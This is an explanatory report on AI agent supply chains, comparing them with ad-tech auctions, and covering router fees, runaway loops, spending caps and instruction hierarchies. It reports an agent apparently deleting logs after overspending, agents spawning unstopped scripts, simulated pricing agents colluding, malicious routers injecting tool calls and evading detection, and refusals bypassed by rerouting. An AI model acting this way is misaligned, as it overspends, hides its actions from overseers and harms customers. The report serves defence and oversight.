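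Google must instead connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers collect bids from many exchanges, and AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026). A court-appointed monitor will oversee compliance with the order, which will last six years rather than the 15 the government wanted.

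Montoya considers this too weak, since the government had shown that Google kept finding new ways to favour itself whenever it dropped a policy its customers disliked. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission took a similar view of the same conduct, saying that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. The argument for the judge's approach is that equal access could bring most of the benefits of a sale with less disruption. That depends on the monitor noticing unequal treatment that publishers missed for years.

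It will take a while to find out who is right. On 2 October the two sides filed a draft judgment with competing versions of many clauses. Rijo (2026) reports in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* that publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months under Google's wording. The draft also excludes search, social media, mobile apps and streaming TV, so it would not affect most of the money in online advertising.

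### Who stands between an agent and a model

The AI chain has several kinds of intermediary, and they don't all receive the same information.

| Intermediary | What it does | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Passes requests to one of several providers | Every prompt and reply it handles |
| Cloud reseller | Sells other companies' models through its own cloud service | Prompts and replies, unless its contract or technical design prevents this |
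| Agent platform | Runs the agent for the customer | The goal, the whole conversation and often the agent's credentials |
| Tool server | Supplies a tool, such as a search engine or a customer database | The tool calls it receives |

A tool server receives the least information of any intermediary, but a dishonest one can still do damage. The agent adds the server's output to the next prompt, so the server can influence the model without access to the connection between agent and provider.

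OpenRouter charges the provider's price plus a fee of about 5% to 5.5%, according to Sacra. A customer pays about $105 for $100 of tokens, whereas AdX kept $20 of every $100 that passed through it. But three routers in a row that each add 5.5% would raise the price by about 17%.

How a router charges also affects which models it has an incentive to favor. A router that charges a percentage fee earns more when customers use expensive models, while one that resells at a fixed price earns more when it serves cheap ones. A customer who lets the router choose the model should therefore know how it charges and occasionally run the same tasks on a model the router didn't choose.

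PPC Land reported in August 2026 that the large holding companies that own many advertising agencies had also begun reselling AI capacity to clients at a mark-up. It noted that clients benefit from cheap cached tokens only if the agency passes the saving on.

An agency's bill can exceed its cost by much more than the stated mark-up. With OpenRouter's September mix of agent tokens and its prices for Claude Sonnet 5, a million tokens cost about $0.51. An agency that charged the full input price for cached tokens and then added a 10% mark-up would bill $2.29, more than four times its cost. A client that saw only "list price plus 10%" on the invoice would be unlikely to notice. In a KPMG survey that PPC Land cites, only 35% of business leaders said they had full visibility into what their AI systems cost to run.

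Some routers do worse than overcharge. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a study of 428 routers, in which nine (about 2%) added malicious tool calls to replies and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. The study covered "commodity" routers, so its results don't apply directly to large, well-known companies, and they don't show what share of traffic is affected. The counts could also be too low, because two routers adapted their behaviour to avoid detection, and others may have done so successfully.

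Running a router in-house avoids sending requests through an outside company's router, but the router software can still be compromised. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to many AI models, to Python's public software index. These versions collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines that installed them. A company that runs its own router should therefore install only versions it has checked and delay automatic updates.

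### Recording where a price came from

When agents negotiate, an intermediary may pass on a price that nobody offered. IAB Tech Lab found that earlier versions of its ad-buying and ad-selling agents could make up a price per thousand impressions when the real one was missing. An invented price of $12 looks like a real one, and the next agent in the chain may base a counteroffer on it.

In July 2026 the organisation released version 2.3 of its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), a set of standards and software for such agents. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* reports that this version adds a price provenance field, which records where each price in a negotiation came from. A company can then require its agent to stop and report a missing price if the field doesn't point to a real source. The release also includes what TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab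 Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* calls "server-side trust verification" wherever a price can change, so the safeguard doesn't depend entirely on the agent following its instructions.

Competition among real bids didn't remove the need for such a field in open auctions. Under Last Look, many real bids competed, and publishers still couldn't tell how AdX had arrived at the winning price. Fernandez (2026), in *AI ad-buying agents entered 86% fewer auctions and paid 13.4% less*, overestimates open auctions in arguing that they never needed the field because a made-up price would lose to a real one.

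Fernandez is right that competition is weaker when few buyers take part. The data come from the analytics company DataBeat, which found that in June 2026 agents entered 86% fewer auctions than conventional buying platforms and paid $6.13 per thousand impressions, 11.8% less than the platforms' $6.95. The 13.4% in the headline is how much more the conventional platforms paid. The agents may have paid less because they chose better or because they faced fewer rivals, but the data don't show which, or whether the agents' ads were as effective.

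A dishonest seller can use a provenance field to label an invented price as a genuine quote, so a buyer should ask for the original quote and compare a sample with the seller's own records. Buyers of AI services could likewise ask resellers to state, for each charge, the upstream provider's price, the number of cached tokens and the reseller's mark-up. They could then compare the upstream price with the public price list.

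AAMP 2.3 also lets a buyer's agent reject sellers that the company hasn't approved. The agent checks the list of approved sellers before it considers a seller and again just before it completes a purchase. The check is off by default, so a buyer has to turn it on.

### Checking an agent's chain

A company can adapt the advertising checks to its own agents. It has to check connections to tools as well as models, and repeat the checks whenever a supplier or setting changes.

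1. **List the companies involved.** The agent's settings and network logs show which addresses it contacts directly. For anything beyond those, the company has to ask each supplier where it sends requests, who can read them and who can change them. It should also ask about backup providers, since a router may use a different route only when its usual one fails.
2. **Confirm each link from both sides.** A reseller's claim that it is authorised to sell a model is worth little until the model's maker or an authorised cloud company confirms it. AI services have no common equivalent of ads.txt, so this may take an email. For advertising agents, IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?* describes a public registry in which companies can list the agents they operate. PPC Land counted only ten entries in March 2026, so a missing agent was no cause for suspicion at that point.
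3. **Sign requests and responses where the other side supports it.** The agent signs what it sends, and the provider signs what it returns. The company then checks that the signed response belongs to the request its agent actually made.
4. **Decide what happens when a check fails.** The agent might use a direct connection to the provider or stop the task. If it carries on with only a warning in a log, the check has protected nothing.

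A proper signature on a response covers more than its text. The Ad Context Protocol, another standard for advertising agents, includes a service that checks claims about a brand. Its *Release notes* require each signed answer to identify the task, the brand, the agent that answered and the caller. The answer must also include a validity period and a hash of the request, which is a short code calculated from the request's text. If anyone edits the request, its hash changes.

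Without the hash, an intermediary could attach a genuine "yes" to a different question. Without the validity period, it could reuse last month's answer after the brand had changed its decision. Without the agent's address, it could present one agent's answer as another's.

An AI model provider would sign its reply together with a hash of the request it received. If a router had added an instruction to the request, the hash wouldn't match that of the request the agent sent. If the router had altered a tool call in the reply, the signature would be invalid. The agent has to check both before it runs the tool call.

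Buyers can't set this up alone, because the signature has to come from the provider. Routers also complicate it, because they legitimately rewrite requests to suit different providers. A router could show what it changed by sending the original request along with its own signed version, but someone would still have to decide whether the change was harmless.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. A provider can sign a reply from a cheaper model than the one it sold, and a seller can sign an invented price. As with signed web requests, anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. The chain may also include an undeclared company, because forwarding everything unchanged leaves every signature intact.

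Signatures don't stop that company from reading and copying the text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside secure hardware that can prove which software is handling the requests. Customers of an ordinary router have to limit what they send through it, for example by keeping passwords out of prompts and connecting directly to the provider for confidential work. They can also put a decoy password in a test request and watch for anyone trying to use it, but this won't reveal a router that only stores what it reads.

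## Stopping bids and repeated requests from escalating

A company that knows every intermediary in its chain can still overspend badly, because programs react to one another much faster than people review invoices. These reactions can raise the price in an auction or multiply the number of requests at a list price. A maximum bid doesn't limit how many times an agent repeats the same call.

### A one-cent bidding war

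*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gives a simple example of a bidding cycle. A search engine sells two ad positions on a results page. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C. Each advertiser pays its own bid for every click and can change the bid at any time.

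1. C bids $2.00, its full value. B bids $2.01, which is enough for the second position, and A takes the top with $2.02.
2. B would earn more at the top, so it bids $2.03. A answers with $2.04, and they go on outbidding each other by a cent.
3. A reaches $3.00. To get back on top, B would have to bid $3.01 and would earn 200 × ($4.00 − $3.01) = $198 an hour. In second position at $2.01 it earns 100 × ($4.00 − $2.01) = $199, so it drops back to $2.01.
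4. A now needs only $2.02 to stay on top. It lowers its bid, and the cycle restarts.

Each bid is the best response to the other advertiser's last bid, so neither advertiser has made a mistake. But the advertiser that reacts faster does better, so both have a reason to pay for bidding robots. If A had a fast robot and B could change its bid only once a day, B would gain nothing by bidding above $2.01. The search engine would then earn about $2.02 per click, even if a click were worth far more to both advertisers.

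Charging each advertiser the next-highest bid instead of its own removes the reason for this particular bidding war. If all three bid their true values, A pays $4 per click and B pays $2. A can't save money by lowering its bid to $4.01, so it has no reason to follow B's bid up and down. The 300 clicks an hour then bring in $1,000, compared with about $750 during the cycle, when bids average about $2.50.

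Real bids followed the same pattern. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) examined bids from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 of the largest keyword markets at Overture, which sold search ads for Yahoo and MSN. Overture offered its advertisers an autobidder that raised bids a cent at a time. When two advertisers switched it on for the same keyword, their bids climbed slowly and then fell suddenly. This sawtooth pattern appeared for most keywords most of the time.

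It is less clear whether the cycles cost Overture money. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which charges each bidder for the value its presence takes away from the others, would have earned 7% to 9% more on popular keywords, those with ten or more bidders on average. For more than nine keywords in ten, though, the estimate was lower than Overture's actual revenue, by an average of 34%. These estimates are probably too low, because the researchers took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its true value, and some would have paid more. The waste is clearer for advertisers, who paid for bidding robots, and the advertiser that valued the top position most held it only about half the time.

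Google introduced the next-highest-bid rule in February 2002 and Overture later adopted it, but bids may have kept changing. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the ads for ten search terms about every seven minutes in the spring of 2005, and at both Google and Yahoo the top ad typically lasted 14 minutes. They couldn't see the bids, so some of the turnover may have had technical causes. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* found evidence of cycles in bidding records from two search engines and argues that they can arise under either rule. But Edelman and colleagues cite an analysis of Google's data by the economist Hal Varian, who found that stable bids explained prices reasonably well.

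A bidding war could start under the newer rule. B's bid sets the price A pays, so B can drain A's budget by raising its bid to $9.99, while still paying only $2 for the second position. A can retaliate by lowering its bid to $9.98, which puts B at the top, paying $9.98 for clicks worth $4.

Search engines can also limit how often bidding software changes a bid, as Yahoo did. Edelman and Ostrovsky warn that such limits keep advertisers from responding to real changes in demand and may make collusion easier.

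### When autobidders never settle

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, by Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), describes how a typical modern autobidder works. The advertiser sets a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible for at most $2 each, and perhaps a budget. The autobidder estimates what each item for sale is worth and sets its bids by multiplying every estimate by the same number, the bid multiplier. It raises the multiplier when results are better than the target and lowers it when they are worse. It also lowers its bids when the budget is running out too fast.

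A return target can make an autobidder pay too much for individual items. In the team's example, an advertiser that bids exactly what each item is worth wins two items with a total value of 8 and pays 7. If it raises all its bids by a sixth, it also wins a third item, worth 7, at a price of 8. The third item costs more than it is worth, but the advertiser still meets its target because it has paid 15 in total for items worth 15. Its higher bids also raise the prices that rivals pay. The rivals then miss their own targets and cut their bids, which allows the first autobidder to bid higher again.

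Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the bids of two such autobidders always settle, although the final bids can depend on the starting ones. With three autobidders, the bids can cycle forever. With larger groups, they can follow patterns that almost repeat but never exactly do.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bids can also be mathematically chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting bids grows until the outcomes are very different. The paper constructs a market whose bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. The construction requires a carefully designed set of items and minimum prices. If the autobidders adjust in separate steps instead of continuously, two autobidders and two items are enough to produce chaos, but only if the steps are large.

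An operator can control how much each update changes an autobidder's multiplier. Suppose the right multiplier is 1.50 and the autobidder starts at 1.40. If each update corrects half of the error, the multiplier moves to 1.45, then 1.475, and so on towards the target. If each update corrects two and a half times the error, the multiplier jumps to 1.65, then 1.275, then 1.84. Real bids can keep swinging, but the swings can't keep growing, because an autobidder that has already won everything gains nothing from bidding more.

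Both papers make the strong assumptions that the same items come up for sale every round, the autobidders know exactly what each one is worth, the targets never change, and there are no budgets. Neither paper measures a real market, so neither shows how often the behavior it proves possible actually occurs. Changing demand might break up a cycle or just make it harder to see.

Bids can be chaotic without being high. Paes Leme and colleagues show that as long as the multipliers stay bounded, each autobidder meets its return target on average over a long period, even if its bids never settle. An advertiser might therefore meet its target over a month and still draw the wrong conclusion from one afternoon's results.

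An advertiser can test whether its autobidder is part of a cycle by holding the multiplier fixed during randomly chosen hours. If prices swing less in those hours than in the others, the autobidder was contributing to the swings, and smaller or less frequent adjustments should help. A maximum bid is useful either way because it limits the loss from a bad estimate, though the advertiser will occasionally miss an item worth more than the maximum.

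### Language models that bid too high

An agent built on a language model can overbid even when it isn't reacting to a rival. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on a task that requires only simple arithmetic. Each model was given an item's value to the bidder and five or seven possible bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each. It had to choose the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the difference between the value and the bid.

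Suppose an item is worth $100. A bid of $70 with a 70% chance of winning has an expected profit of $21. A bid of $90 with a 90% chance of winning has an expected profit of only $9. The models' wrong answers leaned towards high bids like this. For four of the six models, 40% to 48% of the wrong answers on the eBay-based tasks were the highest bid on the list, compared with about 18% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other two models showed little of this tendency. The bids were listed in random order, so the models weren't just picking the last one.

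If winners pay their own bids, the wrong answers given with 768 tokens of reasoning cost bidders 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. This payment rule is the older Overture one, and Khaleti and colleagues note that it has spread in display advertising. Often the model had written down the right numbers but then chose a different bid, or it reached the token limit before it had worked through the list, and bad arithmetic was rarely the cause.

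The shorter token limit was a false economy, since limiting spending on the model can raise spending in the auction. Five of the six models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and they recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over the same model without reasoning. For the four models that the shorter limit hurt most, the extra tokens cost at most about a cent per decision, while the smallest profit at stake was $1.75.

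Khaleti and colleagues also tried an automatic check that compares each answer with the numbers in the model's reasoning. When they replaced the flagged bids with the calculator's, the recovered share at 768 tokens rose from 42–85% to 84–100%. But the check flagged 18–57% of the eBay bids, so having people review them would be a lot of work. Where a formula can cover the whole decision, ordinary software should make the bid.

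These models are far weaker than the best current ones, which may not make the same errors. The experiment also tested single decisions, with no rivals reacting. If many bidders used models that overbid, their high bids would enter the next round's estimates and could push bids up further, but nobody has shown this happening. An auction platform that provides the bidding agent has little reason to investigate, because it earns more when its customers overbid.

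### Sellers' agents that avoid price wars

Sellers can use agents too, and here the worry is that prices climb and stay there. Several teams have put language-model agents in charge of pricing in simulated markets and compared the results with the competitive level, at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports these results for agents that give future profits a lot of weight:

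| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Nobody told the agents to collude, but they could see earlier prices, and their written reasoning stressed the danger of a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fish and colleagues that tested whether such reasoning affects prices. The team inserted text about price wars into an agent's reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher than in the original run, so the reasoning was at least part of the cause.

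Price coordination between agents is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices stayed near the competitive level when one seller used a language model and the other used Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. Agents also coordinated less well when they valued future profits differently. Buyers therefore have more reason to worry about a market in which every seller uses the same model with a similar prompt than about one in which sellers use different software.

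Adding sellers doesn't always solve the problem, though. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents decided how much to produce instead of what to charge. The groups included five and six firms, and prices still averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Improving the agents' prompts may make the problem worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with automatically improved prompts held prices more steadily and carried the behaviour over to new markets.

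All of these are simulations in which the same few sellers meet repeatedly. A real seller of AI services has changing costs and customers who leave, and it may not see its rivals' discounts. Buyers can make coordination harder by asking for private offers and inviting sellers who don't normally compete for their business. They can also watch whether prices follow costs. If computing costs fall and several resellers keep their prices the same, it is a good time to ask for new offers, although the unchanged prices don't prove coordination.

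### How retries multiply

Requests can escalate even when no agents are competing. Suppose an agent calls a tool, the tool sends a request to a router, and the router forwards it to a model provider that is down. The agent, the tool and the router each make up to three attempts. Each attempt by the agent leads to three by the tool, and each of those leads to three by the router, so the provider receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. A fourth program with the same setting would raise the total to 81. Each developer chose a sensible limit, but probably none of them knew about the others.

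Requests can also trigger further requests when nothing has failed. If each one triggers m more on average, a single request leads to m requests in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), for m below 1.

The total is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At m = 1 it has no finite limit. Most runs may still end quickly, but a few go on for so long that the average never settles. An operator who looks only at typical runs could miss the problem.

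Ordinary coding agents are already close to the threshold. In the developers' records described earlier, an instruction led to 8.8 requests on average. The instruction triggered the first request and other requests triggered the remaining 7.8, so m was 7.8/8.8, or about 0.89. A seemingly harmless change that raised m to 0.94 would nearly double the number of requests. The formula assumes that late requests trigger as many others as early ones do, which is only roughly true as an agent gets closer to finishing.

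Because each request includes the conversation so far, costs can grow faster than the number of requests. A run ten times as long as the 31-request Astropy repair would use about 97 times as many input tokens, unless the agent shortened its history.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to scan 6,549 public agent projects for code that allows endless loops. They checked the tool's findings by hand and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects scanned. The most common were retries without a limit, repeated tool calls and agents that could go on talking to each other. In one project from NVIDIA, an assistant that received an empty reply from the model added the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again. It had no maximum number of attempts, so the conversation would keep getting longer for as long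 as the model returned nothing.

The study shows that these projects could loop forever, but it doesn't show that any of them did. It also can't detect an agent that is allowed to continue but makes no progress, so 0.7% isn't an estimate of how many agents get stuck.

Most popular agent frameworks already let developers set a maximum number of steps, but Hou and colleagues found that this limit often doesn't cover the part that repeats. For example, a developer may limit an agent to 20 steps and then add a second program that checks the answer and restarts the agent if the answer is bad. Each run takes at most 20 steps, but nothing limits the number of runs.

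### What runaway agents have cost

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), documents a loop between two agents. The team gave several agents their own email accounts and access to a chat server, and invited researchers to try to break them. One researcher told Ash and Flux, two agents the researcher did not own, to respond to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which the two agents started to design a protocol for coordinating agents.

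The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens by then. At $10 per million that is 60 cents, though the count may leave out text that the agents reread. A loop can apparently run for over a week and cost almost nothing, so its duration is a poor measure of the damage. The agents were also harder to trap in a loop than one might expect. In an earlier incident that looked like an endless loop, a person was prompting the agents every few messages. The team deliberately tried to cause a loop three other times. One attempt ended when Ash found that no more files were changing, and another when Flux stopped the conversation after about six minutes. In the remaining attempt, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.

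Larger losses are on record, but the evidence for them varies. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 reports of overspending from the public bug trackers of agent software. The largest loss was about $2,150, and a fault in Claude Code cost another user $235 in four days. Khan searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the collection can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out companies that don't disclose their bills, which may be why the press reports involve much larger sums.

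*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case of repeated requests, based on a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting the company's accounts when it found a damaged record. The tool for formatting records failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The $50,000 bill works out at about $3 a call, which is a lot for an ordinary model request, so other paid services may have contributed.

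Two other stories need more caution. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a test version of Codex turned one prompt into 826 child tasks. The $78,000 is an estimate, and the agent reportedly deleted most of the logs that could confirm it. In the other story, a group of agents reportedly ran up $47,000 in costs by talking to each other for 11 days. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* (Anhaia) traces this story to a Medium post that the website Tech Startups covered in November 2025. The weekly costs in ZenML's *Production deployment challenges and infrastructure gaps for multi agent AI systems* add up to only $25,658, and they cover four weeks, not 11 days. Something like it may well have happened, but the figure isn't reliable enough to base a budget on.

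### Choosing limits

No single limit covers all of these cases, and each one gets in the way of some useful work.

| Limit | What it is good for | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different auction rule | Removing the reason for a particular bidding war | Bidders look for ways to exploit the new rule |
| Spending cap | Limiting the total loss, whatever the cause | Also stops expensive work that was worth the money |
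| Retry budget | Keeping failures from multiplying | Gives up on some requests that another attempt would have saved |
| Delay between attempts | Giving an overloaded service time to recover | Slows the work and doesn't limit the total |
| Depth limit | Stopping agents that start agents that start agents | Misses one agent that starts hundreds |
| Shut-off | Ending a loop once someone or something has noticed it | Can leave a job half done |

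A spending cap is the most important limit because it works even when nobody foresaw the cause of the spending. But it has to stop the agent's work, and some settings that look like caps don't. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, learned what one of his agents had spent that weekend. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) explains that the agent's account charged his card another $1,000 whenever its balance ran out. An alert doesn't stop the work either. At the accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour, someone who reads the alert after ten minutes has already lost more than $8,000.

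Khan compared several ways of enforcing a cap. Limiting the number of calls worked worst, because calls differ so much in cost. With one provider, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap, although the cap was only about half a cent, so even a few long replies could exceed it many times over. Adding up the cost after each call is better, but lets through the one call that crosses the line. The safest method reserves the highest possible cost before each call:

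1. The software counts the input tokens and assumes that the output will reach its maximum length. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 100,000 input tokens and at most 10,000 output tokens could cost $0.30.
2. If less than $0.30 remains, the software refuses to send the request.
3. Otherwise it sets $0.30 aside and sends the request.
4. When the reply arrives, it subtracts the actual cost, say $0.22, and releases the other $0.08.

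This method sometimes refuses a call that would have stayed within budget. Khan's default version set aside four to six times the actual cost, which ties up money on prepaid accounts. Counting tokens more exactly removed nearly all the excess but added one to two seconds per call. The guarantee also fails for models whose hidden reasoning can exceed the maximum output length, so those models need a separate limit at the provider.

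Several agents that share a budget can exceed a spending cap that would stop a single agent. Suppose $10 remains and five agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and starts a $4 job, so together they spend $20. In Khan's test of this fault, the agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when the software let only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Giving each agent its own $2 also prevents overspending, but in this example no agent could afford the $4 job.

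A company needs spending caps for each task, for everything that one instruction sets off, and for the whole day. It can set the cap per task a little above the cost of the most expensive one in a hundred of its past successful tasks, and someone can approve more for an unusually large job. The cap per task isn't enough by itself, because a cap of $20 would still have allowed $16,520 across 826 child tasks.

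The simplest way to reduce retries is to let only one program in the chain make them, which cuts the 27 calls to three. A retry budget helps when the company doesn't control every program. If a router limits retries to 10% of normal traffic, 1,000 failing requests a minute become 1,100 calls instead of several thousand. The router should also retry only errors that are likely to go away. Retrying can help when a server is overloaded, because the server may recover in a few seconds, but it won't repair a damaged accounting record.

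Programs commonly double the wait after each failed request and add a random delay so that they don't all retry at once. This protects the provider more than the budget. An agent that waits a minute between attempts still makes 1,440 a day. Ash and Flux might never have reached a limit on requests per minute, but an expiry date on the task would have stopped them.

Limits can also trigger the retries they are supposed to prevent. When an agent reaches its cap, the software may return an ordinary error, which another program treats as a temporary fault, so it sends the request again. The refusal therefore has to carry a code that every program in the chain treats as final.

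A depth limit restricts how many generations of agents can follow from one instruction. But if each agent starts ten more, a limit of three generations below the first agent still allows 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. A limit on the total number of agents is therefore more useful, though it should be high enough for ordinary requests. In the developers' records, one in a hundred instructions needed 86 or more agents, and a limit of 50 would have cut off all of those.

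The last resort is to block the calls or stop the agent. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends putting each tool behind a circuit breaker, in addition to a token cap and limits on steps and retries. A circuit breaker blocks calls to a tool after several failures in a row, then lets a single call through to see whether the tool works again. Software can also stop an agent that repeats the same call and keeps getting the same answer, but this will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly, such as one that checks every minute whether a long computation has finished.

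Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can itself cause harm. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, the next run may pay again. A unique code for each payment lets the bank or shop recognise the repeat. The shut-off also has to stop everything the agent started. Ash's two background scripts would have kept running after Ash stopped.

A company can test all this in advance by giving an agent a tool that always fails and a budget of a few dollars. The number of calls should match what the settings allow, and no child task or script should still be running afterwards.

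## Supervising an AI service when no person reads most of its output

An agent can stay within every spending limit and still do the wrong thing. Emailing a confidential report to the wrong customer may take only one request and cost a few cents. To prevent that, a person or another system has to judge what the agent does, and most of the usual safeguards depend on a person reading the model's replies.

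### Safeguards that need a reader

Suppose a landlord uses a model to sort repair requests. A tenant writes that the boiler is noisy and the kitchen smells of gas. The model returns the category "heating", the priority "normal" and a warning to leave the building and call the gas emergency line. The landlord's software can read only the category and priority, so it stores those and discards the warning, which the tenant would have seen in a chat window.

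Other safeguards weaken in similar ways.

| Safeguard | What a person does | What a program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Reads it and takes care | Keeps the fields it needs and drops the rest |
| Request for clarification | Answers it | Makes up an answer, or treats the question as a failed reply and tries again |
| Refusal | Reconsiders or gives up | Rewords the request or sends it to another model |
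| Complaint | Tells the provider that something is wrong | Carries on until the damage shows up elsewhere |
| Rating | Judges whether the answer helped | Sends no rating, or one that another model wrote |
| Common sense | Notices an absurd answer | Passes on any answer in the right format |

A model can't easily adjust to its reader, because it may not know who that is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that a model called through the API can't tell whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its output relates to what such a user sees.

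Refusals are sometimes visible to the public. In January 2024 the website Futurism found Amazon products whose names were refusals from an AI model. The sellers had apparently asked for a product name and published whatever came back. Those listings did little harm, but a router that switches models after any failure, and counts a refusal as one, could get a second model to do what the first had refused without anybody deciding that it should.

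Developers can avoid some of these failures by having the model put warnings, questions and refusals in a separate field, and having the harness alert a person whenever that field isn't empty. They can test this by sending a message like the tenant's and timing how long it takes for a person to be alerted. A human reader's common sense is harder to replace. Simple checks can catch a rent of $0 or a repair date in 1970, but nobody can list every absurd answer in advance.

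### Feedback that no longer comes from users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company's tests before the release had looked good. Users noticed the flattery within days and posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update. If most of the queries had come from agents, the problem might have lasted much longer, since few programs check for flattery in the responses they receive.

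User feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI explained that the update gave more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward flattery. A provider without ratings avoids this source of error, but it also loses the user complaints that exposed this problem and could expose other faults its own tests miss.

People give feedback without meaning to, for instance when they rephrase a question or leave a conversation halfway through. In an agent's logs, however, a repeated request may only reflect a retry setting, and a conversation may stop because the job is done. When a bad answer hurts someone, that person complains to the company whose product they used. The company may not know which request caused the problem, so the model's provider hears about it late or never.

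A provider could ask the calling agent for a rating instead. The agent can often tell only whether the reply let it continue, so it would rate a wrong figure highly if the format was right. An agent that rates 50,000 replies a day would also outweigh 10,000 people who rate one each, unless the provider counts ratings per principal rather than per request.

Outcomes are more informative. A coding tool can report whether a developer kept a change or reversed it within a week, and a travel site can report cancellations. But businesses have little reason to share this data for free, and it reveals something about their customers. It also arrives late, possibly after the provider has replaced the model. To learn of problems quickly, providers will probably have to pay people to use agents and read what the models return at each step.

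### Whose wishes a message carries

The landlord has a second agent that pays bills. It receives a message from the repairs agent: "The owner has approved $4,000 for a new boiler. Please pay the attached invoice." The message would be the same whether the owner approved the payment, the repairs agent misread a request for a quote, or the contractor wrote the sentence into the invoice and the repairs agent copied it.

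Messages between agents are now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI offers a beta service in which one agent starts several others, gives each a part of the work and combines their results. Each agent needs a rule for deciding which messages to obey.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's messages and the user's messages. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking delegates it. Delegation can be implicit. For example, a developer who asks for a new feature presumably wants the agent to follow the project's instruction file, even though the model receives that file as tool output. The 2025 version tells the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk,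 and ask when a possibly intended one could have serious side effects. Any agents the model starts must stay within the limits its user set for it.

OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The new version adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. It also moves the rule on controlling side effects from the fixed rules to those that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this move but reports that Claude Opus found no practical difference. The change could matter in a chain of agents, where the "user" who waives the precaution may be another program.

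Anthropic published the present version of its constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, in January 2026. It also classifies senders by their role in the conversation, and it states that an AI agent can be an operator or user. When Claude starts other agents, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information rather than orders. The constitution also addresses a case nearly identical to the boiler message. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, and relaying an approval through a chain of agents can't expand what it authorizes.

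The two companies therefore agree on most cases. Anthropic gives more explicit guidance on relayed approvals, while the 2025 Model Spec gives more detail on the limits an agent should work within, including a maximum cost and a time when it must stop.

Both approaches depend on the harness assigning roles correctly. In the OpenClaw sessions described earlier, people wrote fewer than a third of the messages labeled "user". If the landlord's harness labels the repairs agent's message "user", the paying agent will give it the owner's authority. Models also don't always follow these documents, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. Ash and Flux, for example, began their nine-day conversation because someone who didn't own them told them to.

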